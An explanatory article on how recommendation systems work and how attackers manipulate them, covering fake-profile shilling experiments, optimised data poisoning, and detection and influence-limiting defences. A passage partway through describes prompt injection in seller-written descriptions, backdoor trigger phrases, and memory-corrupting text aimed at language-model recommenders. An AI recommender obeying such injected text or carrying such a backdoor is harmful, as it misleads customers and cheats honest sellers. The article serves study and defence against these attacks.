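# Recommendation systems and how they are attacked

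## How recommendation systems work and where attackers can reach them

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks options for someone who then decides what to do with them. Netflix uses one to pick the films on a viewer's opening screen, Amazon uses one to suggest products, and social media companies use them to order the posts in a feed. Navigation apps that propose routes and clinical programs that propose diagnoses also fit this definition, though few drivers or doctors would call them recommenders. An early example is Grundy, a program the computer scientist Elaine Rich built in 1979. It asked readers a few questions, sorted them into "stereotypes" and suggested books to match.

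Modern recommenders mostly work from people's behaviour instead of asking them questions. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data come from other users, who provide some of it deliberately through ratings, comments and posts, and the rest by clicking, viewing and buying. Recommenders need to be open to data from many people because the quality of their suggestions usually depends on having a lot of it. But this means anyone who can open an account can contribute, including people who want a particular result, and they may never have to break into a computer to get it.

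### The path of one suggestion

Large platforms have too many items for an elaborate model to score every one for each visitor, so engineers split the work into stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual sequence: candidate generation narrows billions of items to a small set, a ranking model scores that set, and a re-ranking step adjusts the order for aims such as diversity, fairness or revenue.

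The feed of LinkedIn, the professional network, follows roughly this pattern, and Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe it closely enough to trace a single post. Suppose a member opens the app. LinkedIn already holds a history of up to 1,000 posts that it showed her over the past year, each paired with what she did about it. (The history leans towards posts she clicked, because LinkedIn keeps only about a tenth of the others.) Retrieval software gathers candidate posts from several sources, some from her own network and some from strangers. The ranking model then takes the candidates, typically 512 of them, and estimates for each one how likely she is to linger on it, like it, comment on it or share it. Weights combine these estimates into one number, which in its simplest form would be:

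score = w₁ × P(lingers) + w₂ × P(likes) + w₃ × P(comments) + …

LinkedIn chooses the weights, which determine how much a predicted comment counts relative to a predicted like. Business rules then reorder the list before the member sees it. The ranking has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

The recommendation system uses what she does next. An engagement signal is a recorded user action, such as a like, view, block or report, that a ranking system uses. LinkedIn retrains its ranking models on new signals every day, so Monday's likes help to order Tuesday's feed. This cycle, in which users' reactions to recommendations become data for the next recommendations, is called a feedback loop.

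Hertel and colleagues at LinkedIn wrote about accuracy and speed, but some of what they report also bears on manipulation. A member's own history doesn't show how popular a brand-new post is, so the engineers feed popularity figures to the model directly. This improved the model by 2.5 percent on a standard measure of how well it ranks posts that a member will linger on above the rest. Strangers can raise those popularity figures. The engineers also note that very active members dominate each day's new data. They have seen no evidence so far that this worsens the feed for quieter members, which is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about accounts created to click all day.

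### Three designs

Recommenders differ in how they get from the record to the score, and the design largely determines what an attacker has to fake.

The oldest of the common designs compares users or items with one another. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates it with Joe, who likes three films. The software finds other people who liked those three and checks what else they liked. All of them liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so Joe gets that suggestion first; two liked *Dune*, so it comes next. The software can also compare items. The "neighbours" of *Saving Private Ryan* are films that the same viewers tend to rate similarly, perhaps other war films or other Tom Hanks films, and the software uses Joe's ratings of those to predict his rating of this one. A fake profile, an invented user account with a made-up history created to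 influence recommendations, is very well suited to attacking this design. If the invented history resembles Joe's and also contains a top rating for a film the attacker wants to sell, the account becomes one of Joe's neighbours and influences what the software recommends to him.

The next design replaces the direct comparison with learned vectors, which are lists of numbers. Every user u gets a vector pᵤ and every item i a vector qᵢ, and the predicted rating is their dot product:

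r̂ᵤᵢ = qᵢ · pᵤ = qᵢ₁pᵤ₁ + qᵢ₂pᵤ₂ + …

Koren and colleagues explain this with two imaginary scales, one running from films aimed at women to films aimed at men, the other from serious to escapist. In an example with made-up numbers, a viewer called Gus sits at (0.9, 0.8), so he leans towards male-oriented and escapist films. *Dumb and Dumber* at (0.8, 1.0) gives 0.72 + 0.80 = 1.52, so Gus should rate it well above its average. *The Color Purple* at (−0.9, −0.8) gives −1.45, and *Braveheart* at (0.8, −0.9), male-oriented but serious, gives zero, so Gus should find it about average. Real systems of that period used about 20 to 100 scales, many with no obvious meaning because nobody writes them by hand. They also corrected for generous raters and well-liked films. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, the starting guess for Joe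 and *Titanic* is 3.9.

The software finds the vectors by trial and error. It predicts a rating that somebody has already given, measures the error e (the real rating minus the prediction), and nudges both vectors to shrink it. For the item the nudge is:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e × pᵤ − λqᵢ)

Here γ sets the size of the step and λ keeps the numbers from growing too large. The rule treats honest and bought ratings the same way. Because all users share the item's vector, a single false rating shifts the prediction by a tiny amount even for people who have nothing in common with the fake account. Koren and colleagues mention adversarial users who try to tilt the ratings of certain items. They show how to give doubtful observations less weight in training, which helps if somebody can tell which observations are doubtful.

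The newest design uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to read item texts. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, separate systems where the language model itself produces the recommendations from those where it only assists an older design, for instance by turning product descriptions into vectors. They list ByteDance, the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and Amazon, with its shopping assistant Rufus, among the companies that have deployed such systems. A model that understands descriptions can recommend a product that nobody has bought yet, but the seller usually writes the description and could word it to influence the model.

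Language models have not entirely replaced older designs. Before adopting its present ranker, LinkedIn tried one that read each post as text, followed by a question such as "Will the member click on this post?", and used the strength of the model's "Yes" as the probability. It did well on posts from strangers but never beat the existing system in live use, according to Hertel and colleagues. The model made poor use of figures like the number of likes, and the engineers found it hard to express in words how close two members were. It also required more computation, because it needed hundreds of word fragments to represent a post that the present ranker represents with two vectors. The live system still uses a small language model to turn members' profiles into vectors, which help most with people who have done little on the site. Text written by users therefore still enters the system, but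 in a more limited way.

### An adviser and a driver

*Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications*, a September 2020 white paper by Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson of the MIT Sloan School of Management, is built around two use cases. The first is a medical diagnostic system that takes in details such as a patient's symptoms, age and history, and returns a list of probable diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a suggested treatment. The doctor and patient decide what to do, and the system learns from the diagnosis the doctor accepts. The second is a driverless car that recognises a stop sign, determines that it should stop, and brakes. A person can probably override it, but normally nobody intervenes. The car is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses the physical world and acts on it directly.

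Both machines produce a recommendation. According to the MIT team, the main difference is that the car then carries out the next step by itself. The team describes both cases as hypothetical and compiled from real applications, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence about any particular hospital or car. The white paper ends with hypotheses for further study, and the team conducted its interviews later.

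Its practical core is a list of five attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker could get at the system.

| Attack surface | What it includes | An example from the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Training data, the data for checking the model, raw inputs, outputs | Someone alters patient data and causes a misdiagnosis |
| Software | The learning algorithm, the model, the step that turns its output into advice or action | Invisible noise on a photograph makes a model label a school bus an ostrich |
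| Communications | Links between the parts, including the feedback loops | Garbled voice commands, hidden in a broadcast, set off trades |
| Human factor | The people who design, use, manage and protect the system | Staff carry out advice blindly because they cannot judge it |
| Overall system and context | Cloud or local servers, networks, purchased data, company rules | Someone tampers with the policies meant to reduce risk |

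Shukla and colleagues describe two feedback loops. While the system is in use, the model turns raw data into a recommendation, which becomes new training data. During design and evaluation, the trained model's inferences are used to fine-tune it. The first loop is more troubling for a recommender because a doctor who accepts a manipulated diagnosis also gives the system evidence that the diagnosis was right, and the next recommendation builds on that evidence.

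Much therefore depends on whether the doctor notices, and the MIT team is not optimistic. People buy such systems partly to find the "needle in the haystack", the answer no one expected. An odd diagnosis could mean that the software has spotted something rare or that somebody has tampered with it, and the doctor has little to go on if the system gives no reasons. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes this worse, though the white paper does not use the term. The person who decides is therefore a safeguard that the driverless car mostly lacks, but is also one of the five attack surfaces.

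The list is useful to a security manager who must consider every threat, including break-ins. It is less useful for separating attacks that work differently. The school bus example is listed under "software", although the researchers fooled that model by changing only the picture. It seems more useful to group attacks by outsiders according to when the false material reaches the recommender.

### Three ways in

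*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, divides attacks into those made while a model is being trained and those made after it is deployed. Outsiders can also attack a recommender that keeps learning from its audience by reacting to what it has already shown them. An imaginary shopkeeper who sells kettles on a large online marketplace could use all three routes.

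Input manipulation means altering what a trained model reads when it is used, such as a product description or a road sign. For example, the shopkeeper rewrites the kettle's description. This takes no special access, because merchants typically maintain their own titles and descriptions. *GuardAgent* (2026), a paper about detecting such texts, bases its model of the attacker on this fact. The added text may simply praise the product. Wang, Cui and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers added sentences like "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to descriptions to change how often a language model recommended the items. The added text may also be an instruction, such as to rank this kettle first. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction.

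Data poisoning means adding or altering data that a model learns from to change its later output. Here the shopkeeper leaves the description alone and pays for fake reviews and purchase records, which end up in the training data. In Nguyen and colleagues' marketplace example, tampering with a listing or a browsing history sways the recommendations in one customer's current session, while poisoning biases the model for many customers over a long time. The difference in duration looks weaker now that language models read listings, since a doctored description can affect recommendations for every customer for as long as it stays up.

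The remaining route is feedback on earlier recommendations. Accounts controlled by the shopkeeper click on the kettle and linger whenever the marketplace recommends it, and they report a rival's kettle when it appears. This is also poisoning once the clicks reach the training data. We treat it separately because the attacker repeatedly responds to the recommender's output, and because a ranker that uses current popularity figures can respond before any retraining. Real customers then see the kettle more often and some of them click on it too, so its false popularity becomes partly real.

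A single account achieves little with bought reviews or coordinated clicks. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many accounts or devices that pass for independent people. These may be fake profiles with elaborate histories or phones that only report a position on a road.

Some attacks use more than one route. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger phrase in item texts during training, and the finished model then recommends any item whose text contains the phrase, regardless of what the customer wants. Other attacks target language-model recommenders that keep a memory of each user. In one called DrunkAgent, which Wang, Cui and colleagues also describe, text in an item corrupts the memory, so the bias persists after the recommender has read the text.

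### What attackers want and what they know

Security specialists traditionally ask whether an attack harms a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality, and all three apply to recommenders with a little adjustment. An attack on integrity makes the system produce results that suit the attacker instead of serving its purpose, such as ranking the kettle first for people who would prefer another. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service, for example by preventing a shop page from loading. Vassilev and colleagues also include some data poisoning here, and a page that loads promptly is of little use if its recommendations are bad. Confidentiality, which they place under the broader heading of privacy, covers theft of information about the model or the people in its training data. An attacker might steal patients' records from a clinical system,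 or approximate a shop's ranking model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers.

Most attacks in the literature on manipulation concern integrity. Promotion and demotion attacks make a chosen item appear more or less often, while general degradation aims to make recommendations worse overall, without targeting a particular item. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that individual vendors typically want promotion or demotion, whereas a competitor of the whole platform is more likely to attempt general degradation.

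Wang, Yu and colleagues write the poisoner's task as one optimisation inside another. Let D be the genuine data, F the fake data and θ the model's parameters:

choose F to maximise Gain(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises Error(θ; D + F)

The inner part is the platform's ordinary training, which fits the model to whatever data it has. In the outer part, the attacker adjusts the fake data so that this training produces the recommendations the attacker wants. Real attackers also have a limited budget for fake accounts and ratings, and they need to stay hidden. Crude promotion is easy to spot because the model suddenly favours one item above everything else. Nguyen and colleagues therefore distinguish a subtler attack, which promotes the target item while leaving recommendations for other items unchanged.

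It is unclear how hard these attacks are in practice. A recommender learns from patterns in many users' interactions with many items, which makes it somewhat robust. Nguyen and colleagues note that changing a single pixel may be enough to fool an image classifier, whereas a successful poisoning attack on a recommender must inject a great many user-item interactions. But the defender has to find a small number of fake users among a very large number of real ones, whose tastes change with season and fashion, so a filter strict enough to catch the fake users will also remove real customers.

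Attacks are easier when the attacker knows more about the system. In what researchers call a white-box setting, the attacker knows the model and its training data. In a grey-box setting, the attacker knows some of this, perhaps the model's general design or a portion of the ratings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the inside of the system and can only use it as any customer does. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. *GuardAgent* also assumes a black box, because outsiders can rarely see a commercial recommender's parameters. Nguyen and colleagues give more importance to grey-box attacks. The most relevant setting probably varies by platform, since a site that publishes ratings and like counts reveals part of its data even if it hides the model well. A black-box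 attacker can also partly make up for this lack of knowledge by collecting the system's recommendations, training a substitute model to imitate them, and testing the attack on the substitute.

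## The MovieLens experiments with fake film raters

Much of the research on fake profiles uses ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the GroupLens research group runs at the University of Minnesota. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, group members Lam and Riedl (2004) tested how far invented viewers could change such a site's recommendations. A shill is a planted customer who praises the goods. Sony Pictures had provided a recent example in 2001, when it admitted promoting new releases with quotes from critics who did not exist.

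Lam and Riedl ran their experiments on a data set from MovieLens rather than on the live site. It contained 999,799 ratings that 7,463 people had given to 3,404 films on a scale from 1 to 5. They picked 22 target films, ranging from one that nobody had rated yet to one with 2,654 ratings. Then they added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles and compared the predicted ratings before and after. Every fake profile gave the target films 5 stars in a promotion attack and 1 star in a demotion attack.

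The fake raters also had to rate other films, because a profile containing only the target film would not resemble any real user's. Lam and Riedl generated these ratings in two ways. A random profile gives every other film a random rating centred on the average of all ratings on the site, which was 3.6. An average profile centres each rating on that film's own average, so it rates well-liked films high and disliked films low. The average profile requires more knowledge, but MovieLens showed its members each film's average, and the Internet Movie Database publishes similar figures.

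The experiments tested attacks on two versions of the oldest recommender design. The user-based version looks for people who resemble the viewer, and the item-based version looks for films that resemble those the viewer has rated. The table shows how many stars the promotion attacks added, on average, to the predicted ratings of the target films.

| Recommender | Fake profiles | 25 fakes | 50 fakes | 100 fakes |
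|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| User-based | Average | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Twenty-five average profiles, about one for every 300 genuine members, raised the user-based predictions by one star. Using 100 profiles added only about a quarter of a star more. Demoting films was a little harder. One hundred average profiles lowered the user-based predictions by 0.96 stars and the item-based ones by 0.36. Random profiles meant to demote films on the item-based system slightly raised the films' predicted ratings, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

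Few people scroll far, so a film's place on the recommendation list matters more than its predicted rating. In MovieLens's logs, half of all searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 films. Before the attack, members' user-based top 40 lists contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films. After 100 average profiles were added, they contained about eleven. The item-based lists started at an average of 0.24 and stayed below one even under the strongest attack.

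Some of this effect could remain after the fake raters are gone. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues, in which people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to give the item a rating closer to that prediction. Their genuine ratings would then distort the predictions shown to other members.

### The arithmetic of a fake neighbour

The user-based method starts from the viewer's own average rating and corrects it with the opinions of her neighbours:

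prediction = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵥ(rᵥ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ |wᵥ|

Here r̄ᵤ is the viewer's average rating, and the sums run over the neighbours v who have rated the film. For each neighbour, rᵥ is their rating of the film, r̄ᵥ is their average rating over all films, and wᵥ is the similarity between their tastes and the viewer's, where 1 means perfect agreement. Subtracting r̄ᵥ corrects for people who rate everything generously or harshly.

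Take a viewer whose average is 3.0. Two real neighbours, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, each rated the film one star below their own average:

3.0 + (0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−1)) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0

Now an attacker adds three fakes. Each has a similarity of only 0.5 and rates the film two stars above its own average, for instance by giving it 5 when its other ratings average 3:

3.0 + (−1.4 + 3 × 0.5 × 2) / (1.4 + 3 × 0.5) = 3.0 + 1.6 / 2.9 ≈ 3.55

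Each fake rater is less similar to the viewer than either real neighbour is, but the three fakes together have more weight (1.5 against 1.4), and their ratings of the film are further from their own averages. As a result, the film's predicted rating is now well above her usual rating, even though she would probably dislike it.

The sum also suggests that films with few ratings are the easiest to promote, because Lam and Riedl's program used only the 20 people most similar to the viewer among those who had rated the film. A famous film may have 20 genuine raters who all resemble the viewer more closely than any fake does, and then the fakes have no effect. In the experiment, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in how much the attack increased its appearances in the user-based top 40. New films are therefore vulnerable just when their makers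 most want to sell them, and Lam and Riedl suggest that operators seed them with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

A colleague who reviewed the paper suspected that a list of 20 neighbours was too short. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, though the longer list was slightly easier to manipulate.

The item-based method uses a different average:

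prediction = Σ sⱼrⱼ / Σ |sⱼ|

This time the sums run over films j that resemble the target, sⱼ is how closely film j resembles it, and rⱼ is the viewer's own rating of film j. Fake raters can change which films count as similar, and by how much, but they cannot change her ratings. Hundreds of genuine raters may also affect the similarities. This is probably why the item-based figures in the table are so much lower.

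In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) later compared designs using theory as well as data. They too found that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable to manipulation, but that two classes of algorithm, which they call linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust.

### Bestsellers and fan groups

The safety of item-based methods depends on whom the attacker wants to reach. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, a 2005 workshop paper by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, considers an author called Eve who wants a bookshop's recommender to promote her book. One option is a bandwagon profile, a fake customer who gives the top rating to Eve's book and a few current bestsellers, such as *The Da Vinci Code*, and rates other books at random. So many customers have rated the bestsellers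 that the fake profiles will resemble a good share of real ones. Eve needs no data from the shop, because anyone can find out which books are selling well.

Mobasher and colleagues report that bandwagon and average profiles work against user-based systems but do poorly against item-based ones. They therefore designed another kind, the segment attack. Suppose Eve has written a children's fantasy novel and mainly wants to reach readers of Harry Potter. Her fake profiles give top ratings to her novel and to books that fantasy readers love, and the lowest rating to everything else. An item-based system compares books by the pattern of ratings each has received, so it now treats her novel as very similar to Harry Potter. It then uses fans' genuine high ratings of Harry Potter to predict that they will like her novel too. Mobasher and colleagues found this attack highly successful against an item-based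 recommender.

Lam and Riedl's fake raters each rated all 3,404 films, partly because the program gave less weight to the similarity between people who had rated few of the same films. They admitted that an operator could catch such accounts by looking for members with an absurd number of ratings. In experiments on user-based systems, however, Mobasher and colleagues found that average profiles could work just as well with ratings for only a small subset of the items, which removed this easy means of detection.

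### Calculating the profiles

A recipe for fake profiles doesn't account for how a particular recommender will respond to them. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang, Singh and Vorobeychik, 2016) presented a method that instead calculates the fake users' ratings, for attacks on recommenders that learn a vector for each user and item. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the method as a point of comparison, explains that it defines a goal for the attack and then repeatedly adjusts the ratings in whatever direction brings the attack closer to that goal.

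This is the poisoner's two-level problem from the previous section, with exposure (how often real users see the target) as the gain. The attacker chooses the fake profiles F to maximise exposure, knowing that the recommender will learn its parameters θ\* from the real and fake data together. Every change to F changes θ\*, so the attacker has to retrain a model to see whether the change helped. The attacker can't try every possibility. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, 60 fakes may each pick 38 films out of 3,232, and the number of possible combinations has thousands of digits.

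Modern attacks get around this by temporarily allowing a fake user to click on a fraction of a film. Exposure then changes smoothly with the fake data, so the attacker can calculate which small changes to the data increase exposure. After each adjustment, the program keeps the films with the highest values in each profile, turns those values into whole clicks and deletes the rest. Then it retrains the model and repeats these steps. The attacker can't do this on the real platform, so they use their own stand-in model.

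Tang, Wen and Wang published an influential attack of this kind in 2020. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such attacks work with fewer fake accounts. They note that noticeable results had typically required fake accounts equal to at least 1 percent of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. They tested attacks with 0.1 and 0.05 percent.

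IndirectAD promotes one item through another. Suppose a publisher wants crime readers to see an unknown book about beekeeping. Promoting it to them directly is hard because nothing in their histories relates to bees. IndirectAD first looks for a "trigger" item that is easy to promote to those readers, perhaps a detective novel. It gives each candidate one round of trial promotion on the stand-in model and picks the one that gains most. The fake accounts then contain both books, and the optimisation adjusts the rest of each profile to promote the two together. A recommender that learns from which items people consume together will place the beekeeping book close to the novel, and therefore closer to crime readers.

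Mao and colleagues built the stand-in from half of each data set and then attacked models trained on the full set. They measured the percentage of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the item. The table shows the results at the 0.1 percent budget for WRMF, a matrix-factorisation model that learns from clicks and purchases.

| Data | Users | Fakes | No attack | 2020 attack | IndirectAD |
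|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.14% |
| Amazon art supplies | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0 | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

It is impressive that ten accounts had some effect when the older attack had none, but they affected very few people. All the percentages for this group of book readers are multiples of about 0.095, which suggests that the group had roughly 1,050 members, so 1.14 percent would be about a dozen people. The readers in the group also had similar tastes, which makes a good trigger easier to find. When Mao and colleagues targeted randomly chosen readers instead, the figure fell to 0.40 percent.

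Measurements at the smallest budget can be unreliable. On MovieLens-1M, 0.05 percent is a single fake account, and the figure rose from 5.82 to 6.20 percent with it. That increase is smaller than the difference between the two MovieLens-1M figures without any attack, 5.36 and 5.82 percent. IndirectAD's margin over the older 2020 attack is also uncertain. In later runs on the book data with random readers, IndirectAD reached 0.74 percent and the 2020 attack 0.31 percent, so IndirectAD was somewhat more than twice as effective.

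### When the stand-in is the wrong model

All of these calculated attacks assume that profiles that work on the stand-in model will also work on the platform's own model. Xie and colleagues tested this with the 2020 attack, using WRMF as the stand-in. They counted how often at least one of five target films reached a viewer's top 10. When the platform's model was also WRMF, the attack raised this figure by 32 percent compared with no attack. When the platform used one of three other models, the gain was only 16 to 22 percent.

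The optimisation had overfitted the profiles to the exact parameters the stand-in happened to learn, and another model trained on the same data ends up with different ones. A more sophisticated stand-in doesn't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues tried LightGCN, which treats users and items as a network and passes information along its links. Profiles tuned on it worked better against LightGCN itself but worse against WRMF and most of the other models.

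Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a third level to the problem:

choose F to minimise the largest value of Loss(θ\* + Δ) over all small shifts Δ

The loss is low when the attack succeeds. In each round, the program trains the stand-in model on the real and fake data, finds the small shift in its parameters that would raise the loss the most, and applies that shift. It then improves the fake profiles against the shifted model. Profiles that work against the worst nearby model should also work against other nearby models, perhaps including the platform's. The extra step lengthens the calculation by only about 5 percent.

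To support the method, Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss on the real model can exceed the loss on the stand-in. The proof assumes that the real model's parameters are close to the stand-in's. This is a strong assumption, since two factorisation models can make identical predictions from very different vectors, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Xie and colleagues added 60 fake users, equal to 1 percent of the number of real users, to a version of MovieLens-1M, with WRMF as the stand-in. The table shows the percentage of viewers who had at least one of five target films in their top 20.

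| Model under attack | No attack | 2020 attack | 2020 attack with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

BPR learns by comparing pairs of items, and SGL and SimGCL are relatives of LightGCN. Xie and colleagues say that SharpAP improves the result by 48 percent on BPR and 27 percent on WRMF compared with no attack, but the gains are only about 30 and 5 percent compared with the 2020 attack. The results still fit the explanation, since SharpAP helps little where the stand-in was already the right model and considerably more on BPR and LightGCN.

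Mao and colleagues had less trouble getting their attack to transfer to other models. They also tuned their fakes on WRMF, but the fakes sometimes did better against a neural network called Mult-VAE than against WRMF itself. The researchers think this happens because all these models learn from the same record of which items go together. On art supplies, though, the 0.73 percent in the earlier table fell to 0.11 percent when the platform used another neural network, ItemAE. A simple association between two items may transfer more easily than a finely tuned set of clicks, but nobody has compared the two attacks under the same conditions.

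Xie and colleagues also found that unpopular films are harder to promote, which seems to contradict Lam and Riedl. Part of the disagreement comes from whether gains are measured in percentage points or in proportion. On WRMF, SharpAP doubled the share of viewers reached by unpopular targets, from 0.26 to 0.53 percent, while the share reached by popular ones rose by two-fifths, from 8.7 to 12.2 percent. The recommenders also differ in design. In a user-based system, a film with few raters has few genuine neighbours for the fakes to outvote. In a factorisation model, Xie and colleagues suggest, the film's vector lies far from those of most real users, so the fakes have to move it a long way.

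### Finding the fakes

The obvious defence is to find fake profiles and delete them before training. Monitoring the recommender's overall accuracy is not enough, because in Lam and Riedl's experiment no attack increased the average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars, even when the predicted ratings of the targeted films moved by more than a star. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers on features of individual profiles, searched for clusters of similar accounts, and traced suspicious behaviour through the network of users and items.

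Mao and colleagues tested one of these network methods, Catch the Black Sheep, on their own attack. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user. Random guessing would give 0.5. The detector never scored above 0.22, so it consistently ranked the fakes as less suspicious than real users. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78. The detector therefore fails as it stands, but the result doesn't show that the fakes are hard to distinguish from real users.

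A simpler test did better by scoring each profile on how often its pairs of items occur together across the whole data set, without using information about which items the attacker had paired. Against the full IndirectAD attack on books, it reached an AUC of 0.72. Including both the trigger and the target in only 30 percent of the fakes made the attack harder to detect but less effective. The AUC fell to 0.61, about the same as for the 2020 attack, and the proportion of readers who saw the target fell from 0.74 to 0.40 percent.

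Even a good detector struggles to find ten fakes among 21,965 readers. A filter that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of genuine readers would flag about 220 of them to catch at most ten fakes. A platform might accept that if it only gave the flagged profiles less weight, but probably not if it closed their accounts.

Another approach leaves the fakes in place and trains the model to be less sensitive to them. Xie and colleagues tested two defences of this kind. APT adds the defender's own fake users during training so that the model learns to withstand them, and PamaCF disturbs each user's vector during training by an amount suited to that user. They also tested PCA, a statistical method that detects and removes fake profiles. All three reduced the effect of every attack, and PamaCF did best overall. On BPR, it cut the share of viewers with a target film in their top 10 under SharpAP from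 1.81 to 1.46 percent. But the share under the 2020 attack was only 1.25 percent with no defence, so the improvement in the attack was larger than the reduction from the best defence. The pattern was the same on LightGCN.

### The influence limiter

Detection and robust training can both still fail against a cleverer attack. Looking for a guarantee instead, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan introduced an algorithm called the influence limiter in 2007. In their 2008 summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, they compare it to a prediction market, where traders gain or lose depending on whether they moved the price in the right direction.

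The algorithm limits each rater's influence without trying to decide who is fake. For a given viewer, it records how much each rater's opinion of an item changed the prediction she received. If she later rates the item herself, the algorithm calculates whether that change moved the prediction closer to her real opinion or further from it. Raters earn credit for moving predictions closer. The algorithm scales down every rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm the rater could do never exceeds the credit they have earned so far plus a small starting allowance. The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate.

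Suppose that n is 1,000 and c is 10 units of prediction error. A new account can then do at most 0.01 units of harm. An account that has already improved the viewer's predictions by 0.5 units could do up to 0.51 units of harm if it turned malicious, but its net harm would still be at most 0.01. A thousand fake accounts together can therefore do at most 10 units of net damage across all items, regardless of the order in which they rate. The guarantee depends on some technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many of the other raters are honest.

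The algorithm also limits the influence of honest newcomers, because it cannot distinguish a knowledgeable newcomer from a fake. Resnick and Sami measure the loss as the information in a rater's opinions that the system discards, and they prove that for each honest rater it is at most proportional to log(n/c). This bound grows slowly, so raising n/c from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it. Because the bound applies to the total loss over all of a person's ratings, someone who rates hundreds of films will hardly notice it, but someone who rates five and leaves may have almost no influence on anyone.

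Resnick and Sami prove that no algorithm could reduce this loss of information from genuine raters by more than a constant factor. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of them will be right several times in a row by luck, and it takes many ratings to tell them from experts. Any system that limits the influence of lucky guessers must therefore limit the influence of experts for a while too. This also means that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities, since it would have to ignore everyone. A platform that wants to use the guarantee still has to make accounts expensive enough to keep n, the number of fake identities, finite.

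The theorem's limit of c applies only to the recommendations for one viewer, or for a group who all see the same ones, so the total damage over a whole site can be much larger. The theorem defines damage as making the predictions less accurate, so fakes who push a product that the viewer turns out to like count as doing no damage, even if they cheat its competitors. Resnick and Sami emphasise that the algorithm counts only the immediate effect of a rating on the prediction. An attacker who knows how the recommender works could enter ratings that do little immediate harm but distort how the system uses later ratings from other people, and the bound doesn't include that harm.

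### Small data and absent fraud teams

These experiments may be weak evidence about attacks on a real company. The data sets are small and public, and researchers tidy them first. Mao and colleagues, for example, removed people with fewer than five actions from the Amazon and Steam data. The attackers also start out knowing a lot. Xie and colleagues let them see all the real users' data, and Mao and colleagues let them use half the data set, although Lam and Riedl's fakes needed only published averages. Most importantly, the attacker can usually add accounts freely, whereas a real platform can check how quickly an account acts, which device it uses and which other accounts it resembles. Mao and colleagues accept much of this and write that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

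Percentages tend to obscure how much the size of the dataset matters. On MovieLens-1M, the 60 fakes in the SharpAP experiment got a target film shown to roughly 100 more viewers. Xie and colleagues also attacked an Amazon book dataset with 52,643 readers and 91,599 books, again with fakes equal to 1 percent of the users, or 526 accounts. On WRMF, they raised the share of readers who saw a target book from 0.162 to 0.193 percent, which is about 17 more people. Few booksellers would find it worthwhile to create about 30 fake accounts for each additional reader. The attack was probably weaker partly because the catalogue is larger, so far more items compete for the same 20 places.

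The objection is weaker against the findings about design. The user-based method uses the same arithmetic on large and small sites, and a new product on a large site may also have only two or three genuine raters. A large platform's lack of visible trouble doesn't prove much either. Lam and Riedl mention a long-standing MovieLens member who was convinced that people were shilling new films. The two researchers searched the ratings and found no sign of it, but they had also just shown that strong attacks can leave the usual accuracy figures almost unchanged.

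None of these experiments measured whether anyone bought or watched the promoted item, and none included a fraud team that could respond during the attack. Researchers have had to study live commercial sites to learn more about either.

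## Fake clicks and bought reviews on shopping sites

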